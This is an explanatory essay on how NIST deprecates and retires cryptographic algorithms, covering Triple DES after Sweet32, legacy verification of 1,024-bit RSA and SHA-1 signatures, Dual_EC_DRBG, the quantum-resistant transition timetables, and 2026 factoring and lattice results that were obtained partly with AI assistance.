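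The risk depends on how many blocks someone encrypts with one key. *q* blocks form about q²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching, so the expected number of collisions is about q²/2⁶⁵. After 2³² blocks, or 32 GiB (about 34 gigabytes), the expected number is one half, and the chance of at least one collision is about 39%.

Cryptographers had long known this, but nobody had used it against a major internet protocol until Bhargavan and Leurent (2016), in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*, demonstrated the attack now called Sweet32. They ran a malicious script in a browser whose user had logged in to another website. The script made the browser send that site about 200 million requests, each with the same secret login cookie. They recorded the encrypted traffic and looked for collisions between a block of the cookie and a block with known contents to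 recover the cookie, which would let an attacker log in as the victim.

Most collisions revealed nothing new because both blocks were already known, so the attack needed several hundred collisions. Bhargavan and Leurent expected to need 785 GB of traffic and 38 hours to recover a 16-byte cookie, but their experiment took 610 GB and 30.5 hours. Only 1 to 2% of secure web connections used Triple DES at the time, and many of those would have closed long before the attacker had recorded enough traffic.

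NIST's *Update to Current Use and Deprecation of TDEA* (2017) followed on 11 July (TDEA is the formal name of Triple DES). NIST called the attack a serious vulnerability and urged all users to move to AES as soon as possible, but it did not ban the cipher. It planned to cut the data allowed under one key bundle from 2³² blocks to 2²⁰ and to disallow Triple DES in TLS and IPsec, two protocols that carry large amounts of traffic. It also asked the public to suggest a timeline for its remaining uses. The new limit took effect with a revised specification on 21 November (NIST, 2017).

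The end date came later, in March 2019, when Barker and Roginsky deprecated encryption with three-key Triple DES through 31 December 2023 and disallowed it after that, unless other NIST guidance specifically permits it. Existing applications could keep using it until then, but new ones could not. The definitions in that edition don't cover what counts as a new application. An agency that added fifty card readers to an entry system already using Triple DES could have argued that the readers were a new application or part of the existing one.

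This time NIST kept to the date. NIST (2023) confirmed in June that it would withdraw the specification on 1 January 2024 and move products certified to encrypt with Triple DES to a historical list. Decryption is still allowed as legacy use, and the specification stays online for reference. The withdrawal came just over seven years after Bhargavan and Leurent presented the attack.

### How the block limit lowers the risk

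Throughout the deprecated period, NIST limited encryption to 2²⁰ eight-byte blocks (8 MiB) per key bundle, the same limit it had already used for two-key Triple DES. At this limit, the chance of a collision under one key bundle is about (2²⁰)²/2⁶⁵ = 2⁻²⁵, or 1 in 34 million.

| Blocks per key bundle | Data | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2³² (NIST's limit from 2012) | 32 GiB | 39% |
| 2²⁶ | 512 MiB | 1 in 8,192 |
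| 2²⁰ (limit from November 2017) | 8 MiB | 1 in 34 million |

NIST's old limit for Triple DES, 2³² blocks, offered little protection. Bhargavan and Leurent criticise an international standard for calling the same number safe.

The table slightly flatters the new limit, because an agency with the same amount of data now needs 4,096 times as many key bundles, and each has its own small chance of a collision. For *T* blocks in total, with a new bundle every *q* blocks, the expected number of collisions is

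(T/q) × q²/2⁶⁵ = Tq/2⁶⁵

For a given amount of traffic, then, the risk falls in proportion to the limit, by a factor of 4,096.

That is still enough to defeat Sweet32. Under a single key bundle, 785 GB of traffic produces about 300 collisions. With a new bundle every 8 MiB, the same traffic uses about 100,000 bundles and produces an expected 0.003 collisions. To collect 300, the attacker would have to record 100,000 times as much traffic, which would take more than 400 years at the speed of the demonstration. The victim would have to stay logged in throughout.

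However, the limit works only if the software enforces it. The SSH standards recommended changing keys after every gigabyte, but Bhargavan and Leurent found that many popular programs never did. The recipient of a file also may not know whether the sender kept to the limit. In a November 2017 bulletin, NIST advised users to assess the risk of accepting decrypted information if the sender had exceeded the limit.

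The limit also made Triple DES inconvenient for anyone with a lot of data, since the two sides had to agree on keys again for each new key bundle. According to TechTarget, it effectively ruled out Triple DES for TLS, IPsec and large files. It was much less of a problem for small messages. A bank card PIN fits in one 8-byte block, so a cash machine could encrypt a million PINs before it needed new keys. NIST thus kept the cipher available for uses in which it was still fairly safe, while pushing the riskier ones towards AES years before the ban.

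This approach works only when the attack needs a lot of data under one key. Factoring a 1,024-bit RSA key takes the same work whether the key has signed one document or a million, so a similar limit would have done little for signatures between 2011 and 2013. Agencies that kept using such keys during those years accepted a growing risk.

### Do notice periods just encourage delay?

A sceptic could say that these dates mean little because NIST postpones them and users wait for the last one. The record gives some support to the claim that NIST postpones them. All dates below refer to the end of the year.

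| What was to end | First date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Signing with 1,024-bit RSA keys | 2010 | 2013 |
| Encrypting with two-key Triple DES | 2010 | 2015, with a block limit |
| Using the older random number generators | 2015 | No change |
| Establishing keys by methods outside NIST's standards | 2017 | 2020, or 2023 for one RSA format |
| Encrypting with three-key Triple DES | 2023 | No change |

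Postponing a deadline rewards the people who waited. An agency that replaced its 1,024-bit keys by 2010 spent money that others could avoid spending for three more years, and its managers may have concluded that they should wait next time.

NIST's postponement for 1,024-bit RSA looks easier to defend than its postponement for key establishment. NIST published a new estimate of how long an attack on 1,024-bit RSA would take, and outside experts broadly agreed with it. Barker and Roginsky had announced in 2015 that the non-standard methods for key establishment would end after 2017. Fifteen months after that deadline, NIST published the next edition, which had later dates and no reason for the change. The RSA format allowed until 2023 was the PKCS #1 encryption variant that Bleichenbacher had attacked in 1998.

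There is also some evidence that users wait. AES was available from 2001, and agencies could still encrypt with Triple DES in 2023. According to AppViewX's *NIST Releases New Report on Crypto-Agility*, NIST cites this overlap of more than two decades to show how complex such transitions are. In February 2023, ten months before the ban, IBM (2023) promised customers a series of articles on how to keep old DES keys for decryption only and re-encrypt old data with AES. That suggests some customers hadn't finished the transition, though a sensible organisation might leave converting its archives until last.

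Firefox's handling of RC4, another weak cipher, gives a rough idea of whether an immediate ban might have been faster. In version 35, released in January 2015, 20.4% of secure connections used RC4. Version 36, released six weeks later, used it only as a last resort, and the share fell to 0.2%. Most of those connections moved to AES, but the share using Triple DES rose from 0.15% to 1.8%, and more than a year later it was still 1.1%. Browser makers told Bhargavan and Leurent that cutting off this many connections would break too many websites.

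The sceptic has a point about most of the servers that used RC4. They already had AES installed and needed only pressure to switch, so years of notice would just have prolonged the risk. The notice period is for the others, such as Windows Server 2003, which had no AES for secure web connections unless its owner had installed an optional update. If browsers had dropped both RC4 and Triple DES at once, visitors would have lost access to a Windows 2003 server without that update. RSA Conference's commentary on the NIST report that AppViewX describes also names compatibility with older systems as a main reason weak cryptography survives for so long.

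Advance notice also probably doesn't explain the slow retreat from Triple DES. Until 2017, the only date that applied to the three-key version was the general move to 128 bits after 2030, so people kept using the cipher even without an imminent deadline to wait for. An earlier theoretical analysis of the collision problem had led to new security recommendations for IPsec but to no significant change in what people used. Bhargavan and Leurent observe that developers tend to support old ciphers until someone demonstrates a concrete attack. A deadline gives developers another reason to drop a cipher, though NIST announced the one for Triple DES only after the attack.

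NIST made waiting less attractive for Triple DES than it had for 80-bit keys. After November 2017, anyone who delayed moving to AES had to change keys every 8 MiB, and from March 2019 they couldn't use Triple DES in new applications. The owner of a 1,024-bit RSA key faced no comparable restrictions in 2012. They could wait until the deadline, which NIST had already moved once, with almost no inconvenience.

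## What a verified old signature still proves

Agencies stopped signing with 1,024-bit RSA keys at the deadline at the end of 2013, but they kept the documents they had already signed. NIST has never set a date for them to stop verifying those signatures. Under legacy use, an agency can check a contract from 2009 today and its software will report that the signature is valid, but whether the contract is genuine depends on facts the software can't check.

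### From a valid signature to an authentic document

Someone who verifies an old signature usually wants to know whether the named signer really signed the document. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The signature verifies, meaning that it matches the document and the signer's public key.
2. On the date it bears, nobody could have forged it without the private key.
3. It already existed before forging became feasible.
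4. So the holder of the private key made it.

The software establishes only the first of these, which is enough for a current algorithm. If nobody can forge a signature today, every existing signature was made before forging became feasible, whatever date it bears. Once forging is possible, the verifier needs separate evidence of the signature's age. The date in the document isn't sufficient, because a forger would also write 2009.

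A toy RSA key shows why inspecting the signature more closely doesn't help. Suppose the secret primes are 3 and 11. The public key is their product, N = 33, together with a public exponent, e = 3. The owner computes

φ(N) = (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20

and picks the private exponent d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. To sign a document whose hash is 4, the owner raises 4 to the power 7 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check this by raising 16 to the power 3, which leaves a remainder of 4 again.

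An attacker who factors 33 gets the same 20, the same 7 and the same signature, 16. Real keys work the same way, and *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no bug in the software. The PKCS #1 version 1.5 signature format adds nothing random, so a forged signature on a given document is identical, bit for bit, to the one the owner would have made. In the 2015 edition of SP 800-131A, Barker and Roginsky warned of this attack, in which someone works out the private key from the public one, alters the original document and signs it again.

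Even with a weak algorithm, a failed check means that the file has changed or that the signature belongs to some other key. A passed check rules out a damaged file or a clumsy edit, but it is weaker evidence because anyone who has the private key can produce a signature that passes.

### What NIST advises

The edition in force, from 2019, gives little guidance on the risk of legacy use. Barker and Roginsky refer readters to Appendix A for more, but that appendix is now a list of references. In the 2015 edition it was a short guide to reducing the risk, so the pointer is probably left over from the earlier text.

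The 2024 draft again includes advice, this time in the definition of legacy use. Barker and Roginsky write that software should by default treat the result as having "no more assurance of integrity and/or confidentiality than unprotected data". A contract with a valid 1,024-bit signature should therefore be trusted no more than an unsigned contract from the same folder. Software should also make the difference between legacy and acceptable cryptography clear to the user.

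For signatures, the main danger is that someone approves a payment or installs an update because the check succeeded. Barker and Roginsky suggest treating the signature as invalid even if the check succeeds. They add that in most cases software should not trust a legacy signature without displaying a warning.

Requiring an agency to treat every such signature as invalid is much stricter than the name "legacy use" suggests. But there is an exception for signatures of known age, which gives the agency a reason to verify them. Software may be able to trust the result if other evidence, such as the agency's own logs, shows that the signature "was not altered before" verification with that algorithm became legacy use. Even then, the risk depends on how well the agency has protected the logs.

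The exception is oddly worded. Read literally, it depends on whether anyone altered the signature before the change of status, when forging was hard, and not on whether anyone did so afterwards, when forging got easier. Barker and Roginsky presumably mean that the logs should show the signature already existed, in its present form, before the change.

Even on that reading, the cut-off is awkward for some documents. Verification with 1,024-bit keys moved to legacy use at the end of 2010, but agencies could still sign with those keys for another three years. A signature an agency made in 2012, within the rules, can't meet the draft's condition because no log can show that it existed before the change, even though it may be just as genuine as one from 2010. The date that matters is when forging became feasible, and the status change is only a proxy for it.

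### Proving how old a signature is

The simplest evidence is a log entry from the day the document arrived that includes a hash of the whole signed file. Its value depends on who kept the log and whether anyone could have edited it later. If an agency and a contractor disagree about a contract, the contractor won't be persuaded by the agency's own log.

To get a trusted timestamp, the agency sends a hash of the signed file to an outside timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together. The authority never sees the document, and neither party to the contract can backdate the result. But a timestamp is itself a signature, so it can also become forgeable over time. If the authority used a 1,024-bit RSA key in 2009, a forger who can factor such keys can now produce a timestamp for any date when that key was valid.

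Archives solve this by renewing the evidence before it becomes forgeable. Internet engineers standardised one method in 2007 as RFC 4998. The archive first hashes every file and combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash is left. With four files, the steps are

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The authority timestamps only the root, so one timestamp can cover the whole archive. Proving that the first file was covered requires only the file, h₂ and h₃₄, from which anyone can recompute the root. For an archive of a million files, each proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

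There are two ways to renew. If the authority's signature is getting weak, the archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new one on that hash, made with a stronger key. It doesn't have to touch the files. If the hash function is getting weak, the archive has to read every file again, hash it with a better function together with all the earlier timestamps, and timestamp the new root. For a contract signed in 2009, the record might look like this:

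| Year | What the archive does | What the new timestamp shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Timestamps the signed contract (SHA-1, 1,024-bit RSA) | The contract existed in 2009 |
| 2012 | Timestamps the old timestamp (SHA-1, 2,048-bit RSA) | The 2009 timestamp existed in 2012 |
| 2014 | Hashes the contract and both timestamps again (SHA-256, 2,048-bit RSA) | All of them existed in 2014 |
| 2029 | Timestamps the 2014 timestamp (SHA-256, quantum-resistant signature) | The 2014 timestamp existed in 2029 |

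To check the record, a verifier confirms that the newest timestamp is secure now and that each earlier one was still secure when the archive made the next. The 2009 timestamp now proves nothing on its own, but the 2012 one shows that it existed before anyone could have forged it.

An archive can't make up for a missed renewal later. If it had done nothing between 2009 and 2026, a new timestamp would prove only that the contract existed in 2026. An archive therefore needs advance notice of a downgrade as much as a signer does, but NIST's tables give no date by which archives should renew.

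A record can also be anchored outside cryptography. Since 1995 the company Surety has printed a hash of its timestamping records in the *New York Times*. To backdate an entry, a forger would have to replace the newspaper in every library that holds it or break the hash function.

An old signature can't establish its own date, but it becomes useful again once other evidence has done so. If a log or timestamp shows that a file existed in 2009, the signature is still needed to show whose key was used to approve it. Together, they support the conclusion that the signer was genuine, provided the private key was still secret at the time.

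### Why old ciphertext is different

An agency can avoid being fooled by a weak signature by refusing to rely on it, but refusing to decrypt a weakly encrypted file gives no similar protection. An attacker who copied the file in 2008 can read it once breaking the encryption becomes feasible, so a ban on decryption would stop only the legitimate owner from reading it.

Barker and Roginsky therefore conclude in the draft that restricting legacy decryption is not an effective way to manage the risk. They recommend telling the user that confidentiality has been lost and replacing any secrets the file may have exposed. That works for passwords and keys, but not for a medical history or an informant's name, which nobody can replace.

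The 2015 guide, by Barker and Roginsky, was less absolute. It distinguished between ciphertext that had crossed the internet, which an adversary might have recorded, and ciphertext that had stayed in secure storage, which might still be confidential. Before sending a stored file anywhere, an agency had to encrypt it again with a stronger algorithm, either after decrypting it or as a second layer. This still seems like the better advice for files that never left secure storage, since the draft would have an agency treat them as exposed by default.

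The difference is mostly about timing. A secret is at risk once an attacker copies the ciphertext, but a forged signature does harm only when someone relies on it, so the recipient can still prevent the harm decades later. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* makes a similar distinction in planning for quantum computers. The company has already moved Chrome traffic to ML-KEM to guard against "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. The paper describes signatures as more complex, with only some uses equally urgent.

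Old ciphertext shares one problem with old signatures. An attacker who has worked out the key can encrypt a new file and slip it into the archive, and whoever decrypts it later will see text the agency never wrote. The tags used to detect tampering have the same weakness, so the 2015 guide told agencies to keep both the data and its tag in secure storage.

### SHA-1 and the honest signer

The hash function SHA-1 has a different status for each kind of use.

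| Use of SHA-1 | 2019 edition | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Making signatures | Disallowed, except in some protocols | Disallowed |
| Verifying signatures | Legacy use | Legacy use |
| Other new protection, such as tags that reveal tampering | Acceptable if collisions don't matter | Deprecated through 2030, then disallowed |
| Processing the results of those other uses | Acceptable if collisions don't matter | Acceptable through 2030, then legacy use |

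SHA-1's end date of 31 December 2030 applies only to uses other than signatures. Agencies may keep verifying SHA-1 signatures indefinitely. Collisions do the most harm in signatures, but the attacks on SHA-1 so far mainly threaten new ones.

In 2017, researchers at Google and CWI produced the first public SHA-1 collision with about 2⁶³ SHA-1 computations, the equivalent of 6,500 years on a single processor plus 110 years on a single graphics chip (GPU). Their method required the two files to begin identically. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin published a more flexible attack, in which the attacker chooses two different beginnings and computes endings that make the hashes match. They ran it for two months on 900 rented GPUs for about $75,000, and estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000.

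Both attacks work only if the attacker creates the two files before anyone signs. If an agency wrote and signed its own report in 2008, an attacker would instead have to find a second file that matches a hash already fixed, which cryptographers call a second preimage. For SHA-1 that takes up to about 2¹⁶⁰ operations, or roughly 10²⁹ times the work of the 2020 collision, and nobody is close to doing it. As long as the signing key is strong, forging a document written by its signer still appears infeasible, so the missing proof of age matters much less.

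The signature proves less if someone else drafted the document. A contractor who could find collisions in 2012 could have prepared two versions of a contract, had the agency sign one and kept the other. The contractor would have had to be five years ahead of the public research, which is unlikely but not absurd for a state-backed company. A timestamp on the SHA-1 hash wouldn't help the agency, because both versions have the same hash. To show which version it signed, the agency would need a log with a SHA-256 hash of the file, or its own copy.

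Marc Stevens, a member of the 2017 team, developed software that detects traces of known collision attacks in a single file, without needing the other file in the colliding pair. An archive could use it to scan its old contracts. No equivalent exists for RSA, because a signature made with a stolen or recomputed key contains no such traces.

### 1,024-bit RSA after the results of 2026

An attacker who can factor the key can sign anything, so the honest signer no longer has an advantage. Both the 2019 edition and the 2024 draft let agencies verify 1,024-bit RSA signatures, but Barker and Roginsky wrote both before the autumn of 2026.

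On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a challenge number of 260 digits, or 862 bits. The previous record had stood since February 2020, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026), an entry in a catalogue of primes. An 862-bit key has about 74 bits of security, according to *New RSA number factored* (Cook). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number using idle GPUs and the company's AI model Claude, as *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports. Weis had Claude adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), which works out at about 1,100 GPUs running at once.

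How much harder is a 1,024-bit key? The running time of the best known factoring method grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, or some 900 GPU-years. The true figure is probably higher, because the formula leaves out practical problems such as memory. Even if it is twice as high, a company with 10,000 GPUs could factor one key in about ten weeks. By the same formula, 2,048-bit keys are much harder to factor, and Ivezic describes them as still out of reach for classical computers.

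In November, Google DeepMind published two further results on 1,024-bit RSA that its AI agents obtained working with cryptographers. Kovacs (2026) adds in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits and longer remain secure.

An attacker can forge an RSA signature without factoring the key if they have access to a device that will sign data of their choice. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, describes how two AI agents repeated such an attack, which another group had carried out over five months. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and finished in under four days. They cut the computation for one forgery from 1,380 processor core-years to 391, mainly by optimising the code. Factoring the same key would have taken between 500,000 and a million core-years.

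However, the attack needs about four billion responses from the signing device, and the DeepMind team used a software simulation of one. It also doesn't work if the device hashes the message itself. If an agency destroyed its 1,024-bit private key in 2013, no device can provide those responses now.

The attack could still matter for old signatures in one way, because the attacker collects the answers before choosing what to forge. In principle, an insider could have collected them in 2012, lost access to the device and forged a document years later. Collecting them at a thousand signatures a second would have taken 46 days and filled about half a terabyte. Few insiders would have gone to the trouble, since they could have had the device sign whatever they wanted at the time, and the attack would help only with documents they hadn't yet thought of.

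DeepMind's other result is a method for factoring many 1,024-bit keys in bulk. The preparation costs about as much as breaking one key, but each key after that costs about a thirtieth as much. If breaking one key separately costs C, breaking *k* keys costs roughly

C + kC/30

For 100 keys, this is 4.3C instead of 100C. Nobody has implemented the method, and the estimate comes from a mathematical model. If the method works, it would matter most for archives, which contain signatures from many retired keys that weren't worth attacking one at a time.

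These results don't directly refute the claim that forging a signature was infeasible in 2009, when the public record was only 768 bits. But they do weaken similar claims about later signatures and better-funded attackers. Much of the recent progress came from better software, which someone else could have written earlier and kept secret. If GPUs double in speed every two and a half years, a job that takes 900 GPU-years now would have taken about 14,400 in 2016. That would have been expensive, but an intelligence agency could have afforded it for an important key. Public results also may not show what is possible today. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports that US agencies warned in December 2026 of AI findings affecting cryptography in use, without naming an algorithm.

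The claim that the signature existed before forging became feasible loses more support. If a contract dated 2009 first turns up in 2027, a valid 1,024-bit signature will be almost no evidence that it is genuine. The owner will need a log or timestamp from well before September 2026, and nobody can say exactly how long before. An archive that has never timestamped its 1,024-bit signatures should still do so now. The timestamps would help against ordinary forgers, who probably can't afford 900 GPU-years yet, but not against a government that may have been able to factor such keys for years.

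I think the permission to verify is still defensible, because a failed check exposes a bad file and a successful one can identify the signer of a file whose age is known. The label "legacy use" is less defensible, because it covers both a SHA-1 signature made with a strong key, which is still very hard to forge, and a 1,024-bit RSA signature, which a large company could probably forge within months. The 2019 edition includes 512-bit DSA keys in this category, although by 2015 researchers had broken Diffie–Hellman keys of that size, which rely on the same mathematical problem. Barker and Roginsky based the lower limits on the key lengths NIST had once approved, so a verifier can't tell from the status how hard forgery is now.

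## When discoveries overtake the schedule

Agencies knew years ahead when they would have to stop signing with 1,024-bit RSA keys and encrypting with Triple DES. Advance notice works if a weakness grows slowly and in public, but some appear suddenly or stay secret. In September 2013 NIST advised everyone to stop using one of its approved random number generators immediately, because of a suspicion that nobody could confirm. In December 2026 NIST had to respond to weaknesses that their discoverers had reported to the government but would not describe in public.

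### Dual_EC_DRBG, a downgrade without a date

Software needs random numbers to make keys. A deterministic random bit generator (DRBG) stretches a short random seed into a long stream of numbers that should look random to anyone without the seed. NIST approved four DRBGs in 2006, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which used elliptic curves and was far slower than the other three.

The standard listed two fixed points, P and Q, on the curve P-256. Multiplying a point by a number gives another point on the curve, but working backwards to the number is as hard as breaking an elliptic-curve key. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, its state, and in each round it computes

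s ← x(sP), output = x(sQ) without its first 16 bits

where x( ) is the horizontal coordinate of a point. Someone who sees only the output can't work out *s*. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = dQ. That person can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, reconstruct the point sQ and multiply it by *d*:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so an attacker who knows it can compute all later output, including keys. To find it, the attacker needs one 30-byte output and a few bytes of the next to check which guess was right.

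Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007. They couldn't show that anyone had *d*, and the standard didn't explain how the points were chosen. NIST left the generator approved, and Barker and Roginsky still listed it as acceptable in 2011. On 5 September 2013, newspapers reported that, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the National Security Agency (NSA) had worked to weaken encryption standards. The *New York Times* linked the documents to this generator. Within a week, NIST advised against using it and reopened the standard for comment. NIST dropped the generator from a new draft in April 2014, and Barker and Roginsky listed it as disallowed in their 2015 edition.

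The same edition let agencies keep using some older generators, as deprecated, until the end of 2015. Dual_EC_DRBG had no deprecated period, and it's hard to see what one would have achieved. Deprecated status leaves the data owner to examine the risk, but here the risk depended on whether a particular organisation had kept a secret number, *d*. Anyone with *d* could break the generator in seconds on an ordinary computer, but if nobody had it, the generator was roughly as strong as the elliptic curve it used. Data owners couldn't find out whether anyone had *d*, and no single estimate of strength in bits could cover both possibilities.

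A limit on use, like the one for Triple DES, wouldn't have helped either, because a single output was enough for the attack. Switching was easy because the same standard contained three other generators, and many products already included one. Two weeks after the news reports, the security company RSA, which had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its BSAFE software, told customers to change the setting. Keys that the generator had already produced were still suspect, so a careful owner had to replace those too.

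The mathematics was the same in 2013 as in 2007, but the news reports had changed what people believed about who might have *d*. If NIST had committed in advance to suspend any generator that could contain a hidden key, it would have acted six years earlier.

### The quantum timetable in draft and final form

NIST's plan for quantum computers relies on dates because nobody knows when one will be able to break current public-key algorithms. Its general key-management guidance had already projected an end date of 1 January 2031 for public-key algorithms with 112 bits of strength. In the November 2024 draft of IR 8547, Cooper and four colleagues at NIST let those algorithms remain in use, as deprecated, for five more years so that agencies could move directly to quantum-resistant ones. They also set the first end date for the stronger quantum-vulnerable algorithms.

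| RSA and elliptic-curve keys | Earlier projection | Draft, November 2024 | Final report, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 bits of strength | Disallowed from 2031 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| 128 bits or more | No end date | Acceptable through 2035, then disallowed | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

In the discussion Moody began, Mike Gardiner found the lower row of the draft odd because it would have let an agency treat a 3,072-bit RSA key as fully approved on 31 December 2035 and forbidden its use the next day. He suggested deprecating every quantum-vulnerable algorithm in 2030 or perhaps 2033.

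That made sense, because key length matters much less against a quantum computer. The work for Shor's algorithm grows roughly with the cube of RSA key length, so going from 2,048 to 3,072 bits multiplies the work by only about three and a half. The same step multiplies the work by 65,536 for a classical computer. The draft had sorted the keys by classical strength, even though its dates were meant to address a quantum threat.

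In its final report of 27 October 2026, NIST stopped treating 2,048-bit and 3,072-bit keys differently, as Ivezic notes. EconoTimes adds that the five years before the ban are meant for lower-risk systems and older technology. From 2031, then, owners of either size will have to examine the risk.

A week after the draft came out, Mike Ounsworth told NIST that it left the agency no way to bring its dates forward if quantum computers arrived early. In the same discussion, John Mattsson welcomed a clear date, while Daniel J. Bernstein had hoped for a much faster schedule for elliptic curves, as long as NIST still allowed them in hybrids.

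Ounsworth was right about the general timetable, but the draft by Cooper and colleagues allowed NIST to set earlier dates in its guidance for individual applications, such as TLS and the identity cards of federal employees. They expected NIST to do this first for key establishment in TLS and similar protocols. Because NIST can also revise its own reports, a clause about early changes would mainly have been a warning to agencies and suppliers not to treat 2035 as guaranteed.

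### Encryption needs a date, but a login can wait for a trigger

The draft also includes a simple rule for when to start, which its authors call Mosca's theorem. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years the transition will take and Z the number of years until a suitable quantum computer exists. An organisation is too late if

X + Y > Z

Suppose an agency's records must stay secret for 25 years and it needs 10 years to replace its encryption. A record it encrypts the old way at the end of those 10 years must stay secret for another 25, so the plan is safe only if no quantum computer able to break the old encryption appears for 35 years. The agency therefore can't wait for some event to trigger the replacement.

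Authentication, such as proving who is logging in, is different because an algorithm only has to be secure at the moment of the check. An attacker who breaks it later can't log in retroactively. Cooper and colleagues therefore let authentication systems keep using the vulnerable algorithms until a capable quantum computer becomes available, and say that people will have to disable those algorithms then. This deadline depends on an event, although the tables of statuses list only dates.

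Some signatures need to be quantum-resistant before a quantum computer can break the current ones. A car or an industrial controller may check the signature on each software update with code that nobody can change after manufacture. If the device could still be running when such a computer arrives, the manufacturer has to build in quantum-resistant signatures from the start. Long-lived signed documents are another case, and Ounsworth complained that NIST's draft made only encryption seem urgent.

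The trigger also works only if a replacement is already in place. If the agency's login system supports only elliptic curves on the day someone builds the computer, disabling them locks out every user. The agency still needs a date for installing the new algorithm, even if it waits for an event before switching off the old one.

### Executive Order 14412

In June 2026, President Trump brought some dates forward by signing Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. It covers high-value assets and high-impact systems, roughly those whose failure would do the most damage. The order and a related White House memorandum, M-26-15, also cover other sensitive systems that the government has prioritized (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*).

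| Systems | Quantum-resistant key establishment | Quantum-resistant signatures |
|---|---|---|
| High-value and high-impact federal systems | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2031 |
| Other federal systems | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2035 |
| New purchases for national security systems | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |

The last row comes from the NSA's own rules, which Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Otto also writes that the order moved the whole federal government's deadline from 2035 to 2030. But EconoTimes, like Matishak and Martin, reports that the earlier dates apply only to the most sensitive systems and that the deadline for the others is still 2035.

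The order largely prevents owners of those sensitive systems from choosing to accept the risk of using a deprecated algorithm. They must replace elliptic-curve key establishment by the end of 2030, when NIST will deprecate it, and they can keep using signature algorithms for only one year after deprecation. Owners of ordinary systems can accept the same risk until 2035.

The order thus accounts for stakes, which Mattsson had found missing from NIST's tables, at least for the highest-stakes systems. It also sets the deadline for encryption a year before the one for signatures, as the threat of "harvest now, decrypt later" would suggest. Because the order is a separate document and leaves NIST's four statuses unchanged, an agency has to check both the order and the statuses.

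### Anthropic's lattice results

The next discoveries became public on 30 November, five weeks after the final report, when Anthropic published its lattice results alongside an assessment by CIRG. It had shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November. The results concerned ML-KEM, for key establishment, and ML-DSA, for signatures, the replacements that agencies were supposed to be moving to.

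What makes the quantum attack striking is how its running time grows. Lattice systems like these work with blocks of *n* numbers. If the number of blocks stays fixed, the attack takes about

n^(c log₂ n) = 2^(c (log₂ n)²)

operations for some constant *c*. Raising *n* from 256 to 1,024 increases (log₂ n)² from 64 to 100, so the exponent grows by 56%. With the earlier attacks it would roughly quadruple. Enlarging the blocks would therefore add much less security than designers had expected.

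NIST's ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards get stronger by adding more blocks while keeping *n* at 256. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it needs, and found that even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break this way. NIST wants the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, so an attack that needs this many operations makes no practical difference. Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system.

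CIRG recommended continuing the transition, since a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It advised adopters to choose the highest security level each application could support, and asked NIST to standardise more algorithms built on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. It also asked AI developers to report which systems they had failed to break and how hard they had tried. Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, although serious failed attempts are some of the best evidence that a system is secure.

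According to Matishak and Martin, Anthropic said that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice. NIST's scheme has no status for an algorithm that has lost some confidence but is still acceptable to use. ML-KEM's status remained "acceptable", although experts trusted it somewhat less than they had a week earlier.

### The weaknesses that nobody would name

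Two days later the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement on a separate matter, saying that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name any algorithms. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly.

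The NSA published separate advice for national security systems the same day, 2 December. It asked owners, operators and suppliers to list the cryptography they use and to start with firmware signatures and other parts that are hard to replace later. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the faster transition.

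Readers looked for clues in the detailed advice. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes its list of algorithms to check for, which includes DSA, some older Diffie–Hellman settings and every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521 for the usual key-agreement and signature methods. The list covers P-256, one of the most widely used curves on the internet. Within hours, Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought, but thought that RSA and P-384 might still work as a stopgap.

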